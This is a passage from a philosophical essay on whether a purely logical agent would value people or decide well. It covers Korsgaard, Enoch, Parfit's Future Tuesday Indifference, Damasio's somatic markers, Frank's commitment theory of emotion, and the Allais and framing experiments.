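The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard tries to close the gap by asking what an agent takes for granted whenever it acts. Korsgaard (2021), in *Valuing Our Humanity*, restates an argument that she first published in 1986. With a step added from her later work, it goes roughly like this:

1. A rational agent can step back from a desire and ask whether it is a reason to act. It therefore pursues a goal only if it takes the goal to be good.
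2. Most of the things that agents want are not valuable in themselves. They matter because somebody cares about them.
3. So when an agent treats its goals as good, it assumes that its own choices can make things worth pursuing.
4. In assuming this, it places a value on itself as a being that chooses.
5. Other rational agents choose in the same way, so it must value them too.

Kant uses "humanity" to mean this capacity to set goals by rational choice, so the argument would apply to any agent with it, human or not. An agent that rejected the conclusion would have to stop treating its own goals as worth pursuing, and would then have no reason to do anything.

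Korsgaard reports that readers have doubted the last two steps. They ask why something that gives value to other things must be valuable itself. She now answers that valuing a person normally means treating what matters to them as though it matters. Someone who pursues a goal only because it is theirs already treats themselves this way. This seems a good answer for people, who tend to assume that their interests count. It is less convincing for a paperclip maximiser, which might treat paperclips as good in themselves and its own choices as a way of getting more of them.

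The move from valuing oneself to valuing others is harder to defend. I can accept that your goals give you reasons, just as mine do for me, and still not care whether you achieve yours. Korsgaard concedes that consistency alone does not force anyone to share another person's reasons. She instead uses the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that nobody could have a wholly private language to try to show that reasons cannot be private either. But two chess players can understand each other's reasons without either wanting the other to win.

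If the argument succeeds, a purely logical agent could not act without valuing people. Korsgaard thinks the argument also extends to every sentient animal, so the agent would presumably treat chickens much better than most humans do.

### Agency and "shmagency"

Korsgaard's strategy is a form of constitutivism, the view that the requirements of reason and morality follow from what it takes to be an agent. Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, objects that this leaves open why anyone should be an agent. Being an agent might be optional, like playing chess, and someone who has no reason to play chess has no reason to follow its rules.

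Enoch imagines a "shmagent", a being that closely resembles an agent but lacks whatever aim is supposed to be essential to agency. If a philosopher tells it that it cannot count as acting without this aim, the shmagent can reply that it is happy to perform "shmactions" instead. To show that this is a mistake, the philosopher would have to give it a reason to be an agent, and that reason could not come from the rules of agency.

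Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, replies that a chess player can leave the board to consider whether the game is worth playing, but nobody can leave agency to consider whether agency is worthwhile, because weighing reasons is part of being an agent. Even someone who takes a sleeping pill, and so gives up agency for the night, first decides that there is good reason to take it. A shmagent that demands a reason to be an agent is therefore already acting as one.

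*Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* offers another reply to Enoch. It argues that agency could give agents reasons to act even if nobody had a further reason to be an agent. This limited claim seems right. Parents, for example, have obligations to their children whether or not they had a good reason to become parents.

Ferrero's reply is strong against a shmagent that argues, but it doesn't address one that makes paperclips without ever asking for a reason. Ferrero accepts that beings utterly indifferent to agency can exist, and denies only that they could challenge it from outside. He also leaves open whether the nature of agency yields any substantive requirements. If it yields only a rule to take the means to one's ends, then Caligula can still be an agent even if agency is inescapable.

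### Parfit's hedonist

The British philosopher Derek Parfit made the more modest claim that a few basic preferences are irrational in themselves. His *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a man who cares greatly about his future pains and pleasures, except those that will happen on a Tuesday. He would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he will be the one it hurts, and that Tuesday is only a name on a calendar. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would.

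Parfit says that a man who prefers the worse of two pains for no reason is irrational. Hume could not fault this man, because he has no false beliefs. Parfit thinks Hume wrongly assumed that reasoning is only about what to believe. In Parfit's view, people also have reasons for acting, and a desire can be criticized if nothing about its object is worth wanting.

Strangeness is not the problem. Parfit mentions someone who likes the idea of parsley on the moon and tries to smuggle some onto a rocket, and calls this "an excellent whim". What makes the hedonist irrational is that he draws an arbitrary line. Parfit gives two further examples:

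- One man cares equally about every day of the next year and half as much about every day after that. He would choose three weeks of pain in 13 months' time over two weeks of pain in 11 months' time, because he counts the three weeks as one and a half.
- Another gives generously to flood victims who live less than a mile from his home and nothing to those a mile and a quarter away. He is not trying to limit his spending. He just cares much less about them.

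Both are cruder versions of ordinary people, who care more about this afternoon than next month and more about neighbours than strangers. Parfit does not think it irrational to favour one's own community, but many philosophers do think it irrational to care less about pain because it is further in the future. If they are right, a purely logical agent would be less inclined than most people to put off going to the dentist.

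It need not be selfish either. Parfit imagines choosing a painful death to save several other people, even though he knows the rest of his life would have been well worth living. He sees nothing irrational in this choice if it is what he most wants when he is thinking clearly.

Decision theory doesn't seem able to explain on its own what is wrong with Parfit's hedonist, because his preferences at any one moment can satisfy all four axioms. He can lose money, but only because his preferences change overnight. On Monday he would pay $10 to move a mild operation from Wednesday to Tuesday, although it would then be agonising. On Tuesday morning he would pay another $10 to move it back, leaving him with the original operation and $20 less. If he foresaw the change, he could avoid the loss by refusing to pay on Monday.

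The philosopher Sharon Street therefore considers a man who stays indifferent to pain during Tuesday itself. According to *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), she argues that he is not obviously irrational once we imagine him in detail. She compares him to a monk who feels the heat of burning coals but stays calm and hardly suffers.

The same essay replies that Street has changed the example. A man who does not suffer on Tuesdays has an ordinary reason to schedule his operations then. To test whether he really discounts Tuesdays, we could let him choose between a machine that makes him suffer moderately on Wednesday and one that makes him suffer intensely on Tuesday while convincing him that it is Wednesday, so that he doesn't feel his usual calm. Choosing Wednesday would show that he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, while choosing Tuesday would look as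 irrational as it did in the original example. This seems to be a good answer to Street, although a committed follower of Hume could still call choosing Tuesday bizarre without calling it a mistake.

The hedonist could also remove the arbitrary line by ceasing to care about future agony on any day of the week. In *Parfit's Ethics*, Chappell argues that this would only make him more consistently irrational. In his later work, Parfit held that everyone has a reason to want to avoid future agony, whatever they care about now. Anyone who thinks all reasons come from desires has trouble agreeing, because a person might have no desire to avoid future agony.

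The philosopher David Sobel suggests a repair: the person will have a reason to escape the agony once it starts, and that later reason may give them a reason to prepare now. Chappell answers that this might explain why the person should act, but not why they should want to avoid the agony. It also gives the later desire to escape pain no more weight than an equally strong desire to count blades of grass. Chappell expects readers to find that troubling, and most of them probably will.

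### The coherent monster

It is harder to show that an agent is irrational when its goals are terrible but don't depend on arbitrary lines. Philosophers often imagine an ideally coherent Caligula, named after the Roman emperor, who wants above all to torture people. His preferences satisfy every axiom, and he has thought them through.

Parfit's early view gives this position little support, since he says that having no concern for others is deplorable but "may not be irrational". He also makes a stronger argument. Suppose Caligula tries to avoid his own future pain because it will hurt. As Chappell explains, how a pain feels does not depend on when it happens, which is why it makes sense to care about next year's pain. It also does not depend on who has the pain, so Caligula has the same reason to spare his victims.

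Caligula can escape the argument by giving up that reason. He could say that he avoids future pain only because he now happens to want to, just as he happens to want to torture people. Under Parfit's argument, people who care about their whole future and nobody else's must become either more impartial or more like Caligula, but the argument does not settle which. Parfit's claim that everyone has a reason to avoid agony would rule out the second option, but Caligula does not accept that claim.

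Rationalists can fairly reply that they do not need Caligula's agreement. An argument can be sound even if someone refuses to be moved by it. Carroll's Tortoise never accepted the conclusion about the triangle, and nobody thinks that this refuted Euclid. The two cases are not quite alike, since nearly everyone can see what the Tortoise is missing, while philosophers still disagree about Caligula. Still, Caligula's stubbornness is evidence about how he will behave, and it is not enough on its own to suggest that he has made no mistake.

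### Why good ethics can be a poor forecast

Bostrom can grant that there are objective moral facts, and that anyone who fully understood them would be motivated to act on them. A superb planner might still lack the ability to understand them. A rationalist can say that such an agent is not fully rational, and Bostrom need not disagree. Moral rationalists hold that a fully rational agent would do what is right, but this implies nothing about how a particular system will behave until someone shows that the system is fully rational. If full rationality includes responding to moral reasons, skill at chess or chemistry is not enough to show it. An observer would have to see how the system treats people, which is the behavior they wanted to predict.

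Korsgaard writes that an antelope with a lion behind it knows to run, but does not know that it has a reason to run. She thinks only humans can examine the grounds of their actions and accept or reject them, so only humans can be morally good or bad. An antelope gets by without this ability, and a machine might be able to plan decades ahead without ever asking whether its goal gave it a reason to act. Korsgaard's argument would not apply to such a machine.

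The rationalist's best response is that there may be no separate moral faculty, and that perhaps agents discover moral truths with the same general intelligence they use for everything else. *Against Coercion* (2026) takes a hopeful view of this kind about AI. It argues that if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, there is a decent chance that humans and AI systems will come to share moral values, because both are rational agents that can track those truths.

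The comparison with mathematics gives some reason to expect that a very intelligent system would discover moral truths, if there are any. But a system can know a theorem without wanting anything as a result, so it needs some further motive to adopt the values it has discovered. *Against Coercion* itself points out that agents can break moral laws but not physical ones.

Kant thought that people recognise the moral law even while they make exceptions to it, so knowing that someone grasps the law is not enough to predict that they will obey it. We would also have to know what else they want and how strongly they want it. We would not need to know this about a holy will, because it has no inclinations that could interfere.

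## The view that good decisions need emotion

Some neuroscientists, psychologists and economists think that people who lost their emotions would make worse decisions, and that an artificial agent without any might have the same trouble. It could spend an afternoon on a trivial choice, or be exploited by anyone who understood how it reasoned. Kant, by contrast, thought a rational being would want to be rid of inclinations altogether.

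### Two claims about emotion

This view claims both that emotions supply what people care about and that they help people make decisions that would take a lot of computation without them. The two claims have different implications for an emotionless agent given a complete utility function. If emotions only supply goals, the agent has everything it needs. If the second claim is right, the agent will still struggle to decide in time, even though it knows exactly what it wants.

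The first claim is close to Hume's view, and it has some merit as an account of people. Pfister and Böhm (2008), in *The multiplicity of emotions*, review theories on which people choose by estimating how much pleasure or pain each outcome will bring. Someone considering a gamble can do this with only a belief about how losing would feel, without feeling that pain at the time. Lisetti and Gmytrasiewicz (2002), in *Can a Rational Agent Afford to Be Affectless*, add that people who want to suppress emotion for the sake of reason are usually emotionally committed to doing so.

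But this is a claim about where human goals come from, and other agents might get theirs elsewhere. Pfister and Böhm themselves point out that a firm maximises profit, not pleasure. People with feelings own and run firms, so the example isn't perfect, but a designer could presumably give a machine the same goal. The second claim is a bigger problem for a purely logical agent because it applies whatever the agent's goals are.

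### Narrowing the options

Heylighen's frame problem was that no agent can examine everything that might matter. The philosopher Ronald de Sousa argued in *The Rationality of Emotion* (1987) that emotions help people with this problem by controlling what seems salient, which affects what they notice, which questions they ask and which inferences they bother to draw. Someone frightened by footsteps behind them on a dark street stops thinking about their tax return and looks for lit doorways. Pfister and Böhm give the example of a colleague who brags that a prestigious journal has accepted his paper. A listener who feels envy focuses on different things than one who feels admiration.

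The neurologist Antonio Damasio developed a more specific theory from patients with brain damage. The best known is Elliot, whom Damasio described in *Descartes' Error* (1994). Elliot had a good job and a family until surgeons removed a brain tumor, along with the frontal lobe tissue it had damaged. Afterwards he still did well on tests of intelligence, memory and language, but at work he could spend an afternoon deciding whether to sort documents by date, size or relevance. He lost his job, went bankrupt after putting his savings into a venture with a disreputable partner, and his marriage ended. He talked about all this without apparent distress. In the laboratory he could list sensible responses to a social problem and work out their consequences, but said he still wouldn't know what to do.

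Damasio's explanation is the somatic marker hypothesis ("somatic" means bodily). It goes roughly like this:

1. A choice turns out badly, and the person has an unpleasant bodily reaction.
2. The brain associates the reaction with that kind of choice.
3. When the person later considers a similar option, some of the reaction returns, often before they have thought the option through.
4. The person drops the option, or at least becomes wary of it, and reasons about the ones that remain.

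Good outcomes also leave markers, which draw people towards an option. Damasio thought that markers reduce the amount of reasoning people have to do but don't replace it. If Elliot no longer had them, every way of sorting the documents would have seemed equally worth considering.

Elliot's case is suggestive but doesn't prove the hypothesis. The damaged tissue may have had several functions, so he could have lost his feelings and his judgement without one loss causing the other. However, Pfister and Böhm report that other patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the front of the brain, tend to ponder pros and cons endlessly and keep putting off decisions. Damasio and his colleagues also tested the hypothesis with a gambling task.

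Even if Damasio is right about people, a machine might narrow its options without feelings, as chess and Go programs already do. A simple rule would also have spared Elliot an afternoon of deliberation: if finding the better option probably isn't worth another minute's thought, pick one. But the agent can't calculate exactly when to apply this rule, because it would first have to decide how long to spend on that calculation, then how long to spend on that decision, and so on. At some point it has to rely on a quick, unchecked estimate, which need not be a feeling but has to do what Damasio thinks feelings do for people.

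Feelings can also make decisions worse. Damasio described another patient with ventromedial damage who drove calmly across a patch of ice where a driver ahead of him had apparently panicked, braked and skidded. But when Damasio offered him two dates for his next appointment soon afterwards, he spent most of half an hour listing reasons for and against each. When Damasio suggested the second date, the patient agreed at once.

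### Interrupting a plan

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, proposed a different role for emotion in 1967. His models of thinking did one thing at a time, but people have many needs and cannot predict when a threat will appear. Gratch and Marsella's *The Architectural Role of Emotion in Cognitive Systems* quotes his solution, which has two mechanisms. One ends work on a goal. The other, which Simon identified with emotion, interrupts that work so that the system can "respond to urgent needs in real time".

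*Emotions and desires as interrupts*, a book chapter on the theory, gives the example of someone planning dinner on the walk home when a car speeds towards them. The walker has to stop thinking about dinner and following the route home, and use all their attention to get out of the way. The perceptual system can signal danger before it has identified exactly what is wrong. Fear then triggers a ready-made response such as freezing or fleeing, because making a new plan would take too long. Some of these responses have to evolve rather than be learned, because an animal cannot learn from a lethal mistake.

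An agent could instead reconsider its whole plan at every step, but then it would get very little done. Sticking to a plan is useful as long as something can override it. An interrupt lets the agent concentrate on the plan and still respond to the car.

The chapter suggests that an agent with complete knowledge and unlimited computing power might not need emotions at all. A purely logical agent does not necessarily have either. It makes no errors in reasoning, but it could still be hit by a car because it was reasoning about dinner instead of the car.

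Simon's account explains why an agent needs interrupts, but not why it needs to feel anything. A smoke alarm interrupts people without feeling fear, and the term itself comes from computing, where interrupts are routine. Gratch and Marsella think emotion does much more than interrupt. For example, angry or happy people tend to think less deeply and rely more on stereotypes, while sad people tend to process information more carefully. Their computer model, EMA, reproduces some of these wider functions with ordinary planning methods. It assesses how desirable and likely an event is, who is to blame for it and whether anyone can change it. In one example, a friend's departure threatens an agent's goal of having company, and the agent responds by planning to join a club.

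EMA also includes less admirable human responses, such as denial, in which the agent lowers its estimate of the probability that something bad will happen. That may be realistic, but a purely logical agent would have to leave it out. It could also avoid some human fears that are out of proportion to the danger. *Emotions and desires as interrupts* observes that people tend to fear snakes and spiders more than cars, although cars are much more dangerous in modern cities. A designer who wanted the benefits of fear could make the agent's response depend on the actual risk.

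### Making threats and promises credible

The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions also help people by changing what others expect of them. In one of his examples, a thief considers stealing a $200 briefcase that would cost its owner $300 to recover. An owner who cares only about money would do nothing, because going after the thief would leave him $100 worse off. A thief who knows this can safely take the briefcase.

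Now suppose the owner has a reputation for losing his temper. If he would rather lose $100 than let a thief get away, he will go after the thief, and a thief who knows this will leave the briefcase alone. The owner keeps his briefcase and never has to pay the $300.

When anger fails to deter a theft, it raises the owner's loss from $200 to $300. If every thief who got the chance would rob the calculating owner, anger saves money as long as it deters more than a third of them.

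Guilt does for promises what anger does for threats. Pfister and Böhm summarise Frank's example of a business owner who could open a second office but would have no way of watching its manager. The payoffs are as follows:

| What happens | Manager | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| The office never opens | $0 | $0 |
| The manager is honest | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| The manager cheats and feels no guilt | $1,500 | −$500 |
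| The manager cheats and feels guilt equivalent to losing $10,000 | −$8,500 | −$500 |

A manager who feels no guilt will cheat, so an owner who foresees this won't open the office, and both get nothing. A manager prone to guilt will be honest, and if the owner can tell, both get $1,000. The capacity for guilt makes the manager richer, even though it rules out cheating, which would have paid more.

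Better reasoning would not help the calculating owner or the guiltless manager. Both already calculate correctly, but other people can make the same calculations. More computing power would help with the frame problem or with reacting to a speeding car, but it would not make the owner harder to exploit or the manager easier to trust.

However, the calculating owner is an easy target because he cares only about money, not because he is logical. The angry owner also maximises expected utility if his utility function includes the satisfaction of catching the thief. *Emotions*, a textbook chapter on behavioral economics, similarly describes emotions as changing the payoffs of a game. A purely logical agent that wanted thieves punished would be as safe as the angry owner, provided that thieves knew this. Frank's mechanism therefore works partly by giving the agent a goal, which brings it close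 to the first claim about emotion.

*Emotions as strategic signals* argues that Frank's theory depends on "constrained maximization", the philosopher David Gauthier's idea that a rational agent can adopt a policy of cooperating with like-minded partners and keep to it even when cheating would benefit it more. Critics say that an agent that still cares only about its own gain will have no reason to keep to the policy when it could gain by cheating. This objection is weaker if guilt and anger change what the agent wants, because the agent then has a reason to follow through.

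Some experimental evidence suggests that anger makes threats more credible. *The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions* used an ultimatum game, in which one player offers a share of some money and the other accepts or rejects it. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. Before making an offer, players saw a film clip of an angry or neutral face together with a written demand. When the demand was for 70% of the money, players offered more if the face was angry. When it was for an even split, the face made no difference, presumably because people already found that threat believable. Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025) apply the same idea to promises in *Promises and Punishment*. They propose that a promise raises the other person's expectations, so that if it is broken, that person becomes angry enough to pay to punish the promise-breaker. In their experiment, promises led to cooperation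 and broken promises led to costly punishment.

But if a face on film can raise offers, people have a reason to fake anger. Frank answers that emotions are hard to fake and that involuntary signs such as blushing reveal what people really feel. Collins (2012), in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, doubts this because many psychopaths manage to appear trustworthy. Frank's argument does not require the signs to be perfect, and he expects some cheaters to survive among a majority of honest people. But anger and guilt become less useful as the signs become less reliable.

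### Getting the same benefit without anger

An agent has less need of anger if it can commit itself in advance. Before any theft, the calculating owner could sign a contract that makes him forfeit $150 if he fails to go after a thief. Once the briefcase is stolen, going after the thief costs him $100 overall, while doing nothing means forfeiting the $150. He will therefore go after the thief, and a thief who has read the contract will stay away.

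As a more radical solution, Bostrom suggests that an artificial agent could make honoring its earlier commitments a final goal and let others verify that it had done so. It would then keep its promises and carry out its threats because it wanted to. Potential partners would have reason to trust it, and thieves would have reason not to steal from it. Guilt and anger provide the same reasons in humans, but the agent's goal would not be an emotion.

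The reply works only if others can check the commitment before they act and trust that it will last. A thief who has never heard of the contract will take the briefcase anyway, and the owner will then have to pay the $300. An agent that can rewrite its goals might also show a partner one goal today and have a different one tomorrow. Bostrom has in mind agents that change their goals both flexibly and transparently. An agent that could change them secretly might be harder to trust than a person who blushes when lying.

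Repeated dealings sometimes make even binding oneself in advance unnecessary. An owner who expects ten more thieves to hear what happened to the first would accept a $100 loss to deter the rest from taking his briefcase. Collins similarly argues against Frank that people often do the right thing because others will find out, and that calculation is sometimes enough. Frank's argument is therefore strongest for strangers who will never meet again and can rely on neither reputation nor an enforceable contract.

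Deliberate commitments might also be better than anger because an agent can choose when to make them. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses, so a driver who cannot back down beats one who can. If neither can back down, they crash, whether they are enraged or bound themselves in advance. But an agent that could see that the other driver had already committed would know not to do the same. Anger can also provoke more anger. Hopfensitz and Reuben, in *The Importance of Emotions for the Effectiveness of Social Punishment*, found that people who are punished often retaliate, and that guilt makes them less inclined to. An emotionless agent that punished people would also risk retaliation.

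### Emotions that fit the facts

Emotion need not conflict with reason. *Feeling Rational* (Yudkowsky, 2007) argues that an emotion is irrational only if it rests on mistaken beliefs, or more precisely on bad ways of forming beliefs. If a hot iron is approaching your face and you stay calm because you believe it is cool, your calm is as misplaced as fear of a cool iron would be. Yudkowsky treats calm as an emotional state that can be wrong, instead of a neutral default. On this account, clearer thinking might make feelings stronger, since people sometimes avoid grief or fear by refusing to face the facts.

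Yudkowsky does not treat emotions as evidence about everything. If you believe that a goblin in your closet has tied your shoelaces together, being angry with the goblin should not make you more confident that it exists. The economist Robin Hanson commented that strong emotions may be appropriate in many situations but still tend to go with bias. That seems right about people, so an emotion can fit the facts and still distort the next judgement.

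*Contra this post from the Sequences*, a reply to Yudkowsky, calls his hot-iron test a type error. A critic commenting on the original essay compares the test to calling a tap irrational for running hot because somebody turned the wrong knob. This complaint is partly about words. More importantly, the test is limited because facts alone do not determine which emotion fits. Fear of a hot iron makes sense for someone who cares about getting burned. An agent that knew the iron was hot and calmly stepped aside would also pass, so the test permits emotions without requiring them.

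Pfister and Böhm also think emotions are rational when they are appropriate, but they call it clearly irrational to grieve over something that nobody could have foreseen or can undo. Yudkowsky would presumably disagree, because he calls it rational to feel sad on waking from a dream that a dead brother is alive. Each side may be right about a different question, because grief can be an accurate response to a loss without helping anyone decide what to do next.

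### What an agent without emotions would need

If the second claim is right, an emotionless agent will decide badly unless it has substitutes for what emotions do. It would need a quick way to discard options and stop deliberating, an alarm that could override its plans, and a way to convince others that it would keep its word. Lisetti and Gmytrasiewicz think designers should build some of the functions of emotion into rational agents, partly because calculating the best action takes so much computation.

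An agent with good substitutes for emotion might behave much like a sensible person, although it would probably be more cautious around cars than spiders. Without those substitutes, it should fail in ways that most people do not. It might solve a difficult planning problem and then be unable to choose an appointment time, or lose money to anyone who realised that it would never retaliate. It would do best at solitary tasks that involve few options, no urgency and no need for others to trust it.

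## Which human departures from rational choice are mistakes and which express values

People regularly break the axioms of expected utility theory, and sometimes turn down free money. Some of these choices look like mistakes that a better reasoner would avoid. Others may express values such as fairness or security, and an agent with the same values would make them however well it reasoned. So an agent with human values but no reasoning errors would differ from us only where we make mistakes, and it is often hard to tell which choices are mistakes.

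### The Allais paradox

The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known example in 1953. His amounts were in francs, but later experimenters often used dollars. People choose between A and B, and then between C and D:

| Option | Chance of $5 million | Chance of $1 million | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| B | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| C | 0 | 11% | 89% |
| D | 10% | 0 | 90% |

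Many people choose A because they would rather be sure of $1 million than risk getting nothing. They then choose D, because 10% and 11% seem about the same and $5 million is a lot more than $1 million.

No utility function fits both choices. Write u₀, u₁ and u₅ for the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Someone who maximises expected utility and prefers A to B must have:

u₁ > 0.10u₅ + 0.89u₁ + 0.01u₀

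Subtracting 0.89u₁ from both sides gives:

0.11u₁ > 0.10u₅ + 0.01u₀

If the same person prefers D to C, then:

0.10u₅ + 0.90u₀ > 0.11u₁ + 0.89u₀

Subtracting 0.89u₀ from both sides gives:

0.10u₅ + 0.01u₀ > 0.11u₁

The two results contradict each other whatever the three utilities are, so an ordinary dislike of risk cannot explain the choices.

The problem is easier to see as a draw from 100 numbered tickets. Tickets 12 to 100 pay $1 million under both A and B and nothing under both C and D, so they give no reason to prefer A to B or C to D. Tickets 1 to 11 all pay $1 million under A and C, while under B and D ten of them pay $5 million and one pays nothing. The independence axiom requires people to ignore the tickets that make no difference, and anyone who does so will choose either A and C or B and D.

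Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, reanalysed 81 experiments and concluded that the effect is fragile. It is strong when the prizes are huge and imaginary. In one such experiment, 44% of 236 people chose A and D, while only 7% chose B and C, which is also inconsistent. But in a laboratory experiment they cite with small real prizes, only 6 of 74 people chose inconsistently. Weber (2007), in *The effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox*, made the effect disappear by changing how the options were presented, splitting outcomes into smaller chances of the same prize. If a different layout changes people's choices, some of those people were probably confused.

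Other people may have a reason for choosing A and D. Stecher (2020) and two co-authors argue that people particularly dislike receiving nothing. Someone might also expect to feel terrible regret if they turned down a certain $1 million and then won nothing. Winning nothing would then be worse under B than under D, and a utility function could fit both choices. How bad the regret would have to be depends on the other utilities. Suppose winning nothing without regret has a utility of 0, $1 million has 100 and $5 million has 120. Winning nothing under B would then need a utility below −100, so the regret would have to outweigh the benefit of winning $1 million. If $5 million has a utility of only 111, anything below −10 is enough.

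An agent that shared these people's other values but could not feel regret would have no such reason to choose A and D. It would differ from them here because it lacked an emotion, even if they had made no error.

### Framing effects

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people if nobody acted. One group of 152 students chose between saving 200 people for certain and a 1/3 chance of saving all 600, with a 2/3 chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% took the certain option. Another 155 students chose between 400 people dying for certain and a 1/3 chance that nobody would die, with a 2/3 chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of them took the certain option, although saving 200 of the 600 is the same as letting 400 die.

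This reversal is harder to defend than the Allais choices. Someone who chooses A and D can point to a real difference between the two questions, since only A guarantees a prize. In the disease problem, the outcomes and probabilities are the same in both versions, so no way of valuing lives or weighing risks can justify preferring the certain option in one version and the gamble in the other.

One objection is that people might take "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be, which would make the certain option better in the first version than in the second. *Exactly* (2013), a replication on the research blog Data Colada, found that the effect survived more precise wording. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* (DeKay and Dou, 2024) shows that the effect can shrink or reverse depending on whether each description mentions the people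 saved, the people lost or both. But *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (DeKay, 2026) found that some effect remains even when both options are fully described.

The effect is probably smaller than the original experiment found. *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic* (Gaines, 2025) reports that when 36 research teams repeated the experiment, they found an effect roughly 53% to 67% as large. Gaines gave a Covid version to 1,000 Americans in 2020 and found a gap of only about 5 percentage points, although most other replications during the pandemic found a clear effect.

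Framing can also make people choose something that is worse by any standard. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two decisions together:

- a certain gain of $240, or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000
- a certain loss of $750, or a 75% chance of losing $1,000

In the experiment, 73% of participants chose a certain gain of $240 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Together these amount to a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose the opposite pair, a 25% chance of winning $1,000 and a certain loss of $750, which amounts to a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. When the experimenters showed the combined bets to another 86 people, all of them chose the second, which is better whether they win or lose.

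Some of the appeal of certainty in Allais's problem may also come from framing. In another experiment, Tversky and Kahneman described a game with a 25% chance of reaching a final stage. Before the game began, players had to choose between a certain $30 at that stage and an 80% chance of $45, and 74% chose the $30. Other people saw the same overall odds multiplied out, as a 25% chance of $30 or a 20% chance of $45. Presented this way, the $30 did not feel certain, and only 42% chose it.

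### Money pumps

An agent with circular preferences can lose money by paying for swaps that take it back to where it began. Philosophers call this a "money pump".

The Allais choices allow a similar scheme. Suppose Maria prefers D to C, but would take a certain $1 million over a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. An organiser gives her option C, and then:

1. Maria pays $1 to swap C for D.
2. The organiser draws one of the 100 tickets and reveals only whether its number is 11 or lower. If it is higher, Maria wins nothing, as she would have under C, and she has lost $1.
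3. If it is 11 or lower, Maria now has a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. She would rather have the certain million that C would now give her, so she pays another $1 to swap back.

Maria ends up poorer than if she had kept C, whatever the ticket's number. If she would instead prefer the 10 in 11 chance, the organiser can give her B and charge her $1 to swap it for A. If the number is 11 or lower, the organiser can then charge her another $1 to swap A back for B.

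Maria can avoid losing money in two ways. If she looks ahead and sees that she will swap back, she can refuse to pay for D, but that leaves her with C, which she likes less. She could also decide to keep D whatever the organiser reveals, but that means turning down a certain million when she would rather have it. Either way, her preferences create a problem that an expected utility maximiser would not have.

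This may not be a serious problem, though. The scheme needs an organiser who knows Maria's preferences and makes the right offers in the right order. Most people never meet one, and anyone who loses $2 can refuse to play again. A money pump shows that certain preferences can cost money, but someone who has them might reasonably think they are worth the cost.

### Rational agents that do not maximise expected utility

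Some philosophers reject the assumption that every violation of the axioms is irrational. Lara Buchak argues in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) that rational agents can differ in how much they care about a gamble's worst outcomes, even if they agree about the probabilities and the utilities. On her theory, an agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the chance of getting at least that much. For a gamble with three outcomes:

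value = u(worst) + r(chance of at least the middle outcome) × [u(middle) − u(worst)] + r(chance of the best outcome) × [u(best) − u(middle)]

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the agent is cautious and treats a 50% chance of doing better as though it were worth 25%. Take a cautious agent for whom nothing has a utility of 0, $1 million has 1 and $5 million has 2:

| Option | Calculation | Value |
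|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × (2 − 1) | 0.9901 |
| C | 0.11² × 1 | 0.0121 |
| D | 0.10² × 2 | 0.0200 |

This agent chooses A and D without confusion or regret, but Maria's organiser could still make money from it. The agent would pay to swap B for A. If it then learned that the ticket was 11 or lower, it might pay to swap back, because it would value the 10 in 11 chance of $5 million at (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, which is more than the certain million. It would also do worse over thousands of small gambles than an agent that weighted chances normally. That long-run disadvantage matters less for decisions people make only once or twice, such as whether to have risky surgery.

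Even Buchak's theory cannot justify preferring the certain option in one version of the disease problem and the gamble in the other. Under any risk function r, each option has the same value in both versions.

Elliott Thornley's *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023) defends agents that violate completeness. A charity director, for example, might have enough money to teach 100 people to read, teach 101 people to read, or fund a clinic. She prefers teaching 101 people to teaching 100, but cannot rank either project against the clinic. She might swap the larger reading project for the clinic, since she doesn't think the clinic is worse, and then swap the clinic for the smaller reading project. She would then teach one fewer person to read and gain nothing in return.

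She can avoid this, Thornley points out, by never choosing an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. If she had given up the larger reading project, she would refuse the smaller one and keep the clinic. A critic could say that her preferences are becoming complete, since she now acts as though she preferred the clinic to the smaller project. But this happens only because of what she has been offered, and she need not think the clinic is better. Thornley's rule seems to show that an agent can leave some options unranked without being exploited.

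If Buchak or Thornley is right, removing a person's reasoning errors might not turn them into an expected utility maximiser. They could remain cautious, or unable to compare some of the things they value.

### The ultimatum game

The experiment with angry faces used the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a responder a share of some money, and both get nothing if the responder rejects it. The players usually don't know each other and play only once, so a responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero.

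People often reject low offers in the ultimatum game. *Power to Punish Norm Violations Affects the Neural Processes* (Cheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2015) reports that responders reject nearly half of offers below 20% of the total. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2001) compares results from 15 small-scale societies, where the average offer ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. The Machiguenga rejected only one offer, although most of their offers were below 30%. The Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea sometimes rejected offers of more than half, perhaps because accepting a large gift there puts a person in someone's debt. Differences in custom and values are a much more likely explanation for this variation than differences in reasoning ability.

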